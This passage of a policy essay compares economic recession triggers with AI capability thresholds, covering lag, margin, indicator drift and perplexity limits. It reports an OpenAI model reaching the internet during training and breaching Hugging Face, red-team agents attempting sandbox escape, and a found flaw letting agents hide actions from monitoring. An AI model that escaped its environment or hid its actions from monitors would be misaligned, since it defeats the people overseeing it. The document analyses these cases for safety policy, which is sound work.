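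OpenAI said in advance that this pause would end once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had finished further attacks on its own defences. To test those defences, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with internet access barred.

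A rule based on test scores would not have been triggered in the September case, because the model's measured capability had not changed. But OpenAI had learned something new about its own defences. Its safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and the incident proved this wrong. People could act on that at once, as Congress could in March 2020 on the news that shops and offices were closing.

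But both times, OpenAI acted after something had gone wrong. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A rule tied to those signals might have stopped the model sooner, or it might have gone off so often on harmless activity that staff learned to ignore it. We can't tell from two incidents which would have happened, or whether the two-week pause in August was long enough. About a month after OpenAI listed better isolation from the internet among its improvements, a model got onto the internet. The pause may have been too short, or perhaps no pause of reasonable length would have uncovered that gap.

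There is also no useful comparison group. Both cases come from one company, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had kept training. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic's position may have been safer, or its managers may have judged a similar risk differently, and a record of pauses doesn't show which. The August pause also isn't a clean comparison between a rule and a decision made at the time, because a preset threshold and the judgement of the company that paused both played a part.

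Most of the evidence that the pauses worked comes from OpenAI. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research examined the company's internal system in a pilot review earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had since patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes when BNN Bloomberg reported this in October.

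## How late does a trigger fire, and what does a faster one cost?

The rule that Dynan and Elmendorf simulated would have sent out its first payments in July 2008, six months after the recession began. That delay is the trigger lag, the time between the real change in conditions and the response taking effect. Better administration can shorten some of it. The rest comes from waiting for enough evidence, and a rule that requires less evidence will also fire more often when nothing is wrong.

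### Where the months go

Unemployment first has to rise past the threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then has to survey households about one week in the middle of the month and publish the result early the next month. Some rules also average several months. Finally, a tax agency has to send the money.

Dynan and Elmendorf's rule uses no averaging, which makes it easy to trace. Its on-trigger is a rise of at least half a percentage point in three months. In 2020 it would have worked like this:

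| Month | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2019 | This month's unemployment rate becomes the base |
| March 2020 | The rate is at least half a point above December's |
| Early April | The Bureau publishes the March rate, and the rule fires |
| By early May | The first payments go out |

Let t be the month of payment and u the unemployment rate. The newest rate the rule can use is the one for month t − 2, because one month goes on publication and another on sending the money. The rule compares that rate with the one three months before it, which is the rate for month t − 5. Payments therefore start in the first month when

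u(t − 2) − u(t − 5) ≥ 0.5.

This is an ordinary three-month comparison, moved back by two months. For the payments of July 2008, it compares May with February.

Congress was quicker in 2008, as it was in 2020. President Bush signed the Economic Stimulus Act on 13 February 2008, and according to Brookings (2018) the first electronic payments followed in April and the first cheques in May. Congress could act then because it was willing to spend money at roughly even odds of a recession, without waiting for the unemployment rate to confirm one. *If, When, How* (Elmendorf and Furman, 2008) reported that January that many forecasters put the chance of a recession near 50 per cent.

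Delivery still took up much of the time. The tax authority estimated in 2008 that it would need 60 days to program its systems once Congress had settled the details. It also could not send payments during the peak of the tax season, from late January to mid-May, unless it had prepared in advance. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, reported both constraints in her chapter of *Recession Ready* (edited by Boushey, Nunn and Shambaugh, 2019). She argued that the government should do this work before the next recession. That would shorten the lag without any loss of accuracy, because preparing the payment systems early does not add noise to the unemployment figures.

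### Two payroll triggers

A trigger that waits for better evidence fires later, as two proposals from the start of the Great Recession illustrate. In The Wall Street Journal, the economist Martin Feldstein called for Congress to immediately pass a stimulus that would take effect only if employment fell over three months. CBPP (2008), a think tank's paper on the stimulus debate, gave the exact condition: private payroll employment in any month had to be below its level three months earlier. Elmendorf and Furman examined a stricter version, in which the three-month change had to be negative for three months in a row.

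The invented figures below show monthly changes in employment, in thousands. The two cases are a single bad month during steady growth and the start of a recession.

| Month | Bad month: change | Three-month total | Recession: change | Three-month total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +80 | | +80 | |
| 2 | +60 | | +60 | |
| 3 | −190 | −50 | −100 | +40 |
| 4 | +70 | −60 | −120 | −160 |
| 5 | +140 | +20 | −150 | −370 |
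| 6 | +120 | +330 | −200 | −470 |

Feldstein's trigger fires in month 4 of the recession, but it also fires in month 3 of the other case, where employment is growing again a month later. The stricter variant does not fire on that one bad month, and it fires in month 6 of the recession. It can't fire until at least two months after Feldstein's. Dynan and Elmendorf likewise report that, in the historical comparison, the variant would have avoided some very short bursts of stimulus but would have started later in real recessions.

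They call this trade-off unavoidable, because early economic data are noisy and a real downturn looks at first like a bad month. Which side to favour depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose p is the probability that the danger is real. Let B be the harm that acting now would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting now is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, or

p > C ÷ (B + C).

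If missing a recession and giving a needless stimulus do equal harm, a government should act once a recession is more likely than not. If missing a recession does three times as much harm, it should act once the probability of one passes 25 per cent. Elmendorf and Furman did not treat the harm from a needless stimulus as small. They thought no stimulus would be better than one that was badly timed, was badly targeted or permanently raised the deficit.

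### The Sahm rule

Sahm's 2019 proposal used the unemployment rate to start payments to households. She wanted a trigger that was early, ignored random monthly movements, and still worked if the normal level of unemployment drifted over the decades. So the rule first averages the latest three months:

ū(t) = [u(t) + u(t − 1) + u(t − 2)] ÷ 3

A survey error in one month moves this average by only a third as much. The rule then subtracts the lowest such average from the previous 12 months:

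S(t) = ū(t) − min[ū(t − 1), …, ū(t − 12)]

The trigger fires when S(t) is at least 0.5. Because S(t) measures the rise in unemployment from a recent low, the same threshold can be used whether normal unemployment is 4 or 6 per cent.

Averaging delays the signal by about a month. If unemployment has been flat and then climbs by 0.1 points a month, the monthly rate is up half a point in the fifth month, and the average is up half a point in the sixth. Publication and payment would add about two more months. Dynan and Elmendorf's rule would never fire on this climb, because the rate rises by only 0.3 points in any three months. If unemployment climbs by 0.2 points a month, their rule fires in the third month and Sahm's fires in the fourth.

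*Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) tested the Sahm rule on the nine recessions from 1960 to 2022. Sahm had tested it on six of them with the figures available at the time.

| First month of recession | Rule fires, Michaillat and Saez | Delay in months | Rule fires, Sahm |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | September 1960 | 4 | |
| January 1970 | February 1970 | 1 | |
| December 1973 | June 1974 | 6 | March 1974 |
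| February 1980 | February 1980 | 0 | April 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | 3 | November 1981 |
| August 1990 | October 1990 | 2 | November 1990 |
| April 2001 | June 2001 | 2 | June 2001 |
| January 2008 | February 2008 | 1 | April 2008 |
| March 2020 | March 2020 | 0 | |

The average delay in the third column is 2.1 months, and the rule gave no false alarms. The two sets of dates differ partly because Michaillat and Saez use unrounded rates and sometimes assign a crossing to the month before it, if that month's reading was closer to the threshold. This helps explain why they get February 2008 where Sahm gets April.

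Neither set of dates includes the time needed to publish the figures and pay people. Sahm thought her payments would have gone out somewhat sooner than the actual rebates of 2008. That is doubtful, because the April unemployment rate was published in May, after the first electronic rebates went out.

The clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Michaillat and Saez, the threshold is 0.5 because that is the lowest value that would have given no false alarms in this period, so the record partly reflects how economists chose the threshold. The indicator touched 0.5 in June 2003, when there was no recession. The rule fails on data from before 1960. Since Sahm published it, there have been only one slowdown and one recession to test it on, and the recession, in 2020, was obvious without the rule.

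### The false alarm of 2024

The slowdown was gradual. In July, *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (2024) listed the rule's readings for February to June 2024 as 0.27, 0.30, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.43. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in May. On 2 August the Bureau announced that it had risen from 4.1 per cent in June to 4.3 per cent in July, figures reported in The Market Monetarist's *Powell’s Reading List* (2024).

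The average of the three is (4.0 + 4.1 + 4.3) ÷ 3 = 4.13. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.60, so the rule fired with a reading of 0.53.

Michaillat and Saez calculated an indicator of only 0.49 for July using unrounded unemployment rates. The published indicator crossed the threshold that month only because the rates were rounded to one decimal place. The unrounded indicator reached 0.54 in August, so rounding made the trigger fire just one month earlier. If unemployment had dipped in August, whether the government sent out any money would have depended on rounding.

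On the day her rule fired, Sahm herself told a reporter that she was not worried that the country was then in a recession (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). The Congressional Research Service (2024) noted that the economy had grown at rates of 1.4 and 2.8 per cent in the first two quarters, and that the main indicators used to date recessions did not point to one. No recession followed, and in December 2025 Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025) listed the Sahm rule among the trusted indicators that had signalled a recession while the economy kept going.

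Under Sahm's proposal, the 2024 signal would have started payments worth 0.7 per cent of GDP when unemployment was 4.3 per cent. That is about $200 billion, based on Dynan and Elmendorf's estimate that 2 per cent of output was roughly $600 billion in 2025. The payments would not have continued into a second year, because that required unemployment to rise by at least 2 points. Dynan and Elmendorf's own rule would not have fired in 2024.

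AEI's *Democrats’ Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration’s “Strongest Economy” Claims* (2024), which argues against such plans, described a Senate bill that would have used the Sahm rule to start extended unemployment benefits. If Congress had passed the bill, officials would have had to pay those benefits even though the rule's inventor was saying that it was probably wrong.

The Money Illusion's *Claudia Sahm on the risk of recession* (2024) argued that the rule would achieve far more by preventing a recession than by predicting one. But if policymakers respond to a warning and no recession follows, the historical record alone can't show whether the warning was mistaken or the response worked. In 2024, though, output was already growing well when the rule fired, so the rule failed at its intended task of detecting a recession in progress.

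### How early can a recession signal be?

Since then, economists have tried to measure how much accuracy a signal loses by firing earlier. Sikand and Zhang (2026), in *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data*, built 4,356 indicators from GDP figures as first published and tried 2,500 thresholds for each. They kept the 137,457 combinations of indicator and threshold that caught all 12 American recessions between 1947 and 2021 without a false alarm. They then looked for the "anticipation–precision frontier", the combinations that no other beats on both average delay and regularity of timing.

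Two combinations on this frontier had a standard deviation below three months. One fires an average of 3.17 months after a recession starts, with a standard deviation of 2.11 months, and the other fires at 2.92 months, with a standard deviation of 2.29. For a policymaker minimising the average delay plus λ times the standard deviation, the two are equally good when λ = (3.17 − 2.92) ÷ (2.29 − 2.11), or about 1.4. The slower one is better for anyone who puts more weight than that on regular timing. Both are slow compared with signals built from unemployment and job vacancies, the best of which takes 1.2 months, according to Sikand and Zhang.

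In *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026), the earliest of 193 frontier rules gives its warning an average of 208.5 months (more than 17 years) before the recession, with a standard deviation of 158 months. The rule counts as error-free under the study's test, but no finance ministry could use it.

The Sahm rule has performed much worse outside the United States. The OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) applied it to 32 countries, with a separate threshold for each. The rule caught about two-thirds of recessions early, and about a third of its signals were false.

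All of these results come from choosing rules that fit the past. In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, Michaillat (2025, updated October 2026) tested which ways of choosing a rule work on recessions not used to choose it. He constructed 95,832 indicators from American unemployment and vacancy rates since 1929. Only 1,028 could identify all 15 recessions without a false alarm, and none of those used unemployment alone. He then cut off the data at each of seven dates, applied 34 methods of choosing among the error-free rules, and scored each choice on the episode that followed. The methods that picked the rules with the earliest warnings did worst, because an early warning in old data is often partly luck that doesn't carry over to later recessions.

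On average, his best procedure would have given a first warning 1.2 months after the start of each recession since 1978 and reached certainty after 4.8 months. The committee of economists that officially dates American recessions takes 6.3 months, about six weeks longer than the procedure needs to be certain. The committee waits deliberately, because its dates become the official record and it does not want to revise them.

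The algorithm also gave a false alarm in 2024. Its recession probability rose above zero in October 2023 and reached 100 per cent in July 2024. When Michaillat added that episode to the data, the rule the algorithm had used since 1995 was no longer error-free, so the algorithm chose another. In recessions since 1978, the old rule's first warning came after 0.8 months on average, and the new rule's after 2.2 months. Avoiding this one false alarm therefore delayed the first warning by about six weeks on average. In August 2026 the new rule gave a recession probability of zero.

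### The same stages in AI

An AI capability threshold has a trigger lag too, though developers, unlike statistical agencies, do not work to a monthly calendar.

| Stage | Unemployment trigger | AI capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The change occurs | Firms lay people off | A model gains an ability during training |
| Somebody collects data | The Bureau surveys households | Staff run tests, and outside experts may run longer trials |
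| The data become usable | The Bureau publishes, and the rule averages | Staff judge what the scores mean for real-world danger |
| The rule fires | The average crosses the line | Executives decide that the model has reached the threshold, or may have |
| The response takes effect | Households receive money | Engineers build, test and switch on safeguards |

OpenAI got through the last two stages with Astra in 27 days, from its finding on 7 August 2026 to the model's release. It had a head start because it was already tightening its security after the Hugging Face breach. The 27 days don't include however long the model had its hacking abilities before anyone noticed.

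AI developers have one large advantage over finance ministries. They can postpone a release until an evaluation is finished, while a ministry can't postpone a recession until the cheques are ready. If the danger is that customers will misuse a model, the company loses time and money when an evaluation is slow, but the public isn't exposed as long as the company really does wait for the result.

This doesn't help with dangers that begin before release. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. The risks of theft and loss of control begin during training, so a test just before launch may come months too late.

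### ASL-3 and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic dealt with slow evidence by acting before it had proof. In May 2025 it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons for its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model was capable enough to need them.

Suppose tests can only place a model's ability between a low estimate a and a high estimate b, and the model becomes dangerous at D. Under a simple if-then commitment, a company waits for proof of danger and acts when a reaches D. A company that acts once it cannot rule out the danger does so when b reaches D. Poor tests widen the gap between a and b, so the first company acts later and the second acts earlier. Anthropic chose the second trigger, accepting more false alarms in return for a shorter delay.

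The earlier inequality suggests that this was sensible. If a missing safeguard would do 100 times as much harm as a needless one, a company should act once the probability that the safeguard is needed reaches about 1 per cent. When it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had been able to implement ASL-3 on its own and with a reasonable burden on its operations. A company would need stronger evidence to justify safeguards that crippled its product.

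But nobody can yet say whether Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 was a false alarm. Economists could classify the 2024 signal within about a year because they had growth figures and an agreed idea of what a recession is. Nine months after the activation, Anthropic still described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high.

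A wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, should be better evidence. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but the results were still ambiguous. The company's reason was that more powerful models are available by the time researchers finish, which would apply to almost any careful study of this kind.

This staleness matters more for reassuring results than for alarming ones. If a trial finds that last year's model gave novices dangerous help, this year's model probably can too, so the finding still justifies safeguards. A finding of no such help is little evidence about a newer, more capable model. A company that requires trial evidence before adding protections will therefore add them late. Requiring that evidence before removing protections may mean waiting indefinitely, because each new model makes the last reassuring result obsolete.

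Acting early also made it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when it crossed a threshold, the evidence would lead other companies and governments to act too, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". By contrast, the committee that dates American recessions announces its decisions late, and people accept them. A company that acts on weak evidence can protect its own model quickly, but it has little to show a rival or a legislator who doesn't already share its worries.

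### How much margin does a lag require?

If a developer cannot shorten the lag, it can move the line so that the trigger fires before the danger arrives. Suppose an indicator of capability doubles every d months, and the total lag from crossing the trigger line to having working safeguards is L months. During the lag the indicator grows by a factor of 2^(L/d). For the safeguards to be ready when the indicator reaches the danger line D, the trigger line T has to satisfy T × 2^(L/d) = D, which gives

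T = D × 2^(−L/d).

For the current value of d, Fist and Khan cite METR's January 2026 estimate that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, was doubling about every seven months. It is uncertain whether progress has sped up since then. Fist and Khan point out that Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos 5 model suggested a steeper trend, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The table therefore includes a faster case of four months, chosen only for comparison.

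| Total lag L | Trigger line if d = 7 months | Trigger line if d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% of the danger line | 84% |
| 3 months | 74% | 59% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% |
| 12 months | 30% | 13% |

If the danger began when a model could do 40-hour tasks, and safeguards took six months, the trigger would need to be set at about 22 hours if task length doubled every seven months, and at about 14 hours if it doubled every four. These figures are only an illustration. No developer described here has placed a danger line on this scale, and the length of software tasks a model can do doesn't measure its skill with viruses or its willingness to escape control.

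Overestimating the doubling time is worse than underestimating it, because late safeguards leave a dangerous model unprotected, while early ones waste some money. A developer might need six months to prepare safeguards and set its trigger at 55 per cent of the danger line, expecting capability to double every seven months. If capability actually doubles every four months, the indicator reaches the danger line 6 × 4 ÷ 7, or about 3.4, months after the trigger fires, and the safeguards are about two and a half months late. If the developer instead expects four months and the true figure is seven, the trigger fires 10.5 months before the danger line and the safeguards are ready four and a half months early.

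The formula also assumes smooth growth and accurate tests. But models arrive one at a time, and a single model can pass both the trigger and the danger line, as Fist and Khan think Claude Mythos did to some degree in cybersecurity. A developer that tests every three months should add three months to L, because a model could cross the trigger the day after a test. If tests might understate a model's ability by a factor of e, the developer should divide T by e. With a six-month lag, three months between tests, a seven-month doubling time and tests that might miss a third of a model's true ability (e = 1.5), the trigger falls to 27 per cent of the danger line.

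If the margin is too wide, ordinary models cross the line and the trigger is always on. Unemployment rules have this problem even with a small margin. Suppose unemployment is rising by 0.2 points a month and the government wants money to arrive by the time it is up half a point. If publication and payment take two months, the trigger has to be set at 0.5 − (0.2 × 2), or 0.1 points, and unemployment often rises that much in good years. Employ America, a think tank, makes the related point that rules tuned to give no false alarms are useful for responding to a recession but not for preventing one.

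AI developers have more room than this to shorten L, since they can build safeguards before any model needs them. Anthropic defined its ASL-3 protections in considerable detail well before it used them, but it left the later levels largely undefined. Some of what those levels would require may not be possible yet. In a report on protecting model weights that Anthropic cites, RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If nobody knows how to build a safeguard, its L is unknown. As L grows, 2^(−L/d) shrinks towards zero, and the line can't be placed anywhere that gives enough warning. The developer would have to start the work without waiting for a trigger, or be prepared to stop when it reached one.

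## What should the trigger measure?

A trigger can have a generous margin and still fail because it measures the wrong quantity. For a fiscal trigger, Dynan and Elmendorf look for data that arrive soon after conditions change, cover the whole economy instead of one sector, and reflect real changes instead of noise. They also want the data to be linked to economic slack, meaning workers and equipment that stand idle because there is too little demand for what they could produce. This link matters because extra spending can put idle people back to work, but when the trouble is a shortage of oil or parts, it also pushes up prices.

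Their judgements on the three main national indicators come out roughly like this:

| Indicator | Timeliness | Breadth | Accuracy | Link to slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment | Good: monthly | Good | Fair: revisions matter more | Fair: counts people working, not people idle |
| Unemployment rate | Good: monthly | Good | Good: fewer and smaller revisions | Good |
| GDP | Poor: longer delay | Good | Poor: substantial revisions | Poor: responds to supply as much as demand |

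The unemployment rate and payroll employment come from the same monthly report, so neither is available sooner. But payroll employment can rise while the labour market gets worse. Suppose 200,000 immigrants arrive in a month and 150,000 of them find work. Payrolls grow by 150,000, which looks healthy, but the number of unemployed people also grows by 50,000. Dynan and Elmendorf mention the surge in immigration of the early 2020s as one reason to prefer the unemployment rate. Industrial production figures are published sooner than GDP, but they cover only part of the economy.

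The unemployment rate is still an imperfect guide to slack. Blanchard estimated that changes in demand account for 60 to 80 per cent of its variation over two years, and stimulus may not fix the rest. Dynan and Elmendorf suggest that a future trigger could also include inflation, as many rules for setting interest rates do. Such a trigger could withhold stimulus when unemployment and prices rose together.

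### When an indicator drifts or disappears

An indicator's meaning can change while the law stays the same, as happened with the insured unemployment rate used in EB's compulsory test. Over the years, fewer of the unemployed drew regular benefits, so the insured rate fell further below the total rate. As a result, it took a worse labour market than before to reach the statute's 5 per cent threshold.

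Let u be the total unemployment rate and r the share of jobless people who draw regular benefits. If the insured workforce is about the same size as the labour force, the insured rate is roughly r × u, and it reaches 5 per cent when

u = 5 ÷ r.

The line corresponds to total unemployment of about 8.3 per cent if 60 per cent of jobless people draw benefits, and 12.5 per cent if only 40 per cent do. A fall in the share drawing benefits therefore makes the rule much stricter without anyone voting to change it.

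This kind of drift affects EB's look-back less, because r cancels out of its ratio if r has barely changed in two years. A designer who also wants a fixed level would need to check that level every few years against a better measure.

Data can also go missing, and the unemployment rate, which does best on the four criteria, proved the easiest indicator to interrupt. The US government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics never ran its October household survey. It could not reliably ask people weeks later whether they had looked for work in a particular week, so no US unemployment rate exists for that month. The Bureau could still collect October's payroll figures afterwards because employers keep records, and states went on counting benefit claims.

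The effect of a missing month depends on the formula. Dynan and Elmendorf's rule compares two single months, so it could not have been calculated for payments in December 2025, when October was the newest usable month, or in March 2026, when October was the base. The Sahm rule averages three months, so it would have lacked a complete average from October to December 2025. Those three averages stay in its 12-month comparison, so the gap could affect the result until December 2026. EB's total-rate option looks back two years, so the gap would affect a state without an October figure again in late 2026 and late 2027.

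Designers can decide in advance what happens when a monthly figure is missing. A rule could average the months on either side, or calculate a three-month average from the two months available. If the government needs an answer before the next figure arrives, it should probably leave things as they are. Families already receiving extended benefits would keep them, and the missing figure would not start a new programme.

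For AI, the default should lean further towards protection. If a test breaks, or becomes so easy for new models that it no longer separates safe ones from dangerous ones, the developer can treat the threshold as crossed until it has better evidence, much as Anthropic did with ASL-3. This takes time and money, but treating a missing result as a pass could leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

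### Seven candidates for AI

Hardly anyone has applied the four criteria to AI, and they need some adapting. An indicator is timely if it gives a reading before the danger starts, which for theft means before training ends. It is broad if it picks up dangers nobody thought to test for, accurate if it gives the same result no matter who measures it, and well linked if it rises when the danger does. The ratings in the table are inferences, and a specialist could reasonably change several.

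| Indicator | Timeliness | Breadth | Accuracy | Link to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Good: known before training | Good | Good | Poor, and weakening |
| Combined benchmark index | Fair: needs a working model | Good | Fair | Fair: can hide a jump in one skill |
| Perplexity | Good: measurable during training | Fair: misses later training | Fair: depends on the text and how the model divides it | Fair, and weakening |
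| Dangerous-task tests | Fair | Poor: covers only the dangers tested | Fair: often too low | Good |
| Trials with people | Poor: can take months | Poor | Fair | Very good |
| Model's age | Good | Good | Good | Poor |
| Direct risk estimate | Fair | Good | Poor: rests on judgement | Very good, if the estimate is right |

The easiest things to measure tend to have the weakest link to danger, and compute is the clearest example. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained in 2028 just below a fixed compute threshold would match one trained in 2026 with nine times as much compute. Laws can change the threshold, but someone has to notice that it is out of date.

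A model's age is even easier to check. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures (the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario), proposes that developers use AI for their own AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The rule needs no capability test, and it holds companies back more when progress is faster. A nine-month-old model is behind by a factor of about 2.4 if the length of task that models can do doubles every seven months, and by about 4.8 if it doubles every four. AI Futures thinks the rule could appeal to people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development, because they would expect it to change little. The hard part would be deciding which work counts as AI research, and auditors would need to see what the models were doing. They also couldn't tell from a model's age how skilled it is with viruses.

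A combined index measures ability more directly than compute does. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, turns results on many benchmarks into a single score. Unlike compute, this score reflects improvements made after the main training run. AI Futures suggests using something like the index to monitor companies, ideally with some private benchmarks and more attention to risky abilities. But an overall score can hide a large change in one skill. In a simple average of 20 benchmarks, a model that went from 20 to 80 per cent on virology and stayed the same elsewhere would gain only three points.

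Dangerous-task tests would catch that jump if somebody had written a good virology test, but they often underestimate what a model can do. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds on 20 per cent of single attempts, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. For someone who can recognise the success, the model is much more useful than its single-attempt score suggests.

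Averaging reduces the noise in an unemployment survey because those errors go both ways, but it doesn't remove this error, since the average of ten tests that all underestimate the model is still an underestimate. Better testing takes longer. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its staff were improving their methods, and it then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Like the averaging in the Sahm rule, the longer interval gives up some speed for accuracy.

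Trials with people come closest to measuring the danger itself, because they test how much more someone can do with the model than without it. They are slow, as Anthropic's wet-lab trial showed, and what people can do without the model can change over time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a sensible protection against this change in its threshold for novel weapons. The threshold concerns work that would "otherwise" require a world-leading specialist, and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise".

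Without a fixed baseline of this kind, researchers might compare each new model only with the one before it. Suppose each of four generations raises a novice team's chance of success by 5 percentage points. A company might dismiss each 5-point gain as small, even though the fourth model would raise the chance of success by 20 points over the 2023 baseline.

Direct risk estimates avoid the gap between capability and danger. AI Futures would have several outside assessors, each with as much access as an employee, estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would then cap the weighted average of their estimates, perhaps at 1 per cent a month. A company could stay under the cap by making its models safer without making them less capable, an incentive that a limit on compute doesn't provide.

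AI Futures considers this the best approach if governments can do it well, but it worries about incompetent assessors and pressure from the companies. Small errors would also matter a great deal, and probably no assessor could reliably tell a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent monthly risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent. At 2 per cent a month, it would be about 66 per cent.

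### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a new candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores as a first step, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

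Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, this gives the log-perplexity:

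L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens, L is about 0.77 and perplexity is about 2.15. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on computer code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the latest models score below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). If L is the score, e⁻ᴸ gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the right token. That probability rose from about 37 per cent to more than 45 per cent. This may seem a small difference between an early chatbot and a system that can produce new mathematics, and it shows how hard it is to judge danger from this measure.

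Pachocki's best argument for a general measure is its breadth. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he writes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in prediction. He expects more of them when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, where the typical probability is close to 50 per cent. He doesn't know what they will be and concedes that "we may not be testing for them today". A set of dangerous-task tests can't cover an ability that nobody has imagined, but a general measure can show developers that they are entering unfamiliar territory.

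He proposes that developers commit to not passing a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This would give the rule an off-trigger, which most AI thresholds lack, but he doesn't say where the limit should be. OpenAI returned to the subject on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman that argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would use perplexity alongside other tests, and the first cutoff and the evidence needed to pass it are still undecided.

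The best evidence against using perplexity alone is that OpenAI's own scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after the main run and from models that reason before answering. A trigger based on perplexity would have missed nearly all of it. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes still considers perplexity a much better guide than compute, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity can reflect those gains when they improve the main training run, even if compute stays the same.

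The scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per token lower. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so the negative logarithms add up to 80 for each. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, the first scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.64, which appears to put the second past Pachocki's 0.68–0.7 window. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Three defenders of the post replied that it wasn't a specific proposal and that such an adjustment would not be hard.

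Drift is a more serious problem. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so scores rose about half that fast even with perplexity held constant.

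If this holds for the leading companies, a model just behind a fixed perplexity limit would score about 14 points higher after two years, roughly what the open-weight frontier gained in one, so a cap would at best halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, and a cap might change the trend, because companies that could no longer improve the main training run would have good reason to spend more on what comes after it. Ivanov did find much the same result whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. This weakens one objection to OpenAI's figures, that recent models do well on code simply because they have trained on more of it.

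The insured unemployment rate and perplexity have both drifted in a way that makes a fixed threshold trigger too late. The repair is similar for both. Developers could check the perplexity limit against a broader index every six months and tighten it by however much models at the limit had improved. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers caps on compute to this kind of capability limit, partly because companies held behind a capability limit would keep discovering better methods and could advance suddenly once it ended. A company could also deliberately distort the score by making a model worse at predicting text without making it much less useful.

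### How Anthropic's research threshold moved

People can also change an indicator on purpose. Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research several times, and the largest change came in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the wording before and after that change.

| Version | What would cross the threshold |
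|---|---|
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025), lower threshold | A model that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely |
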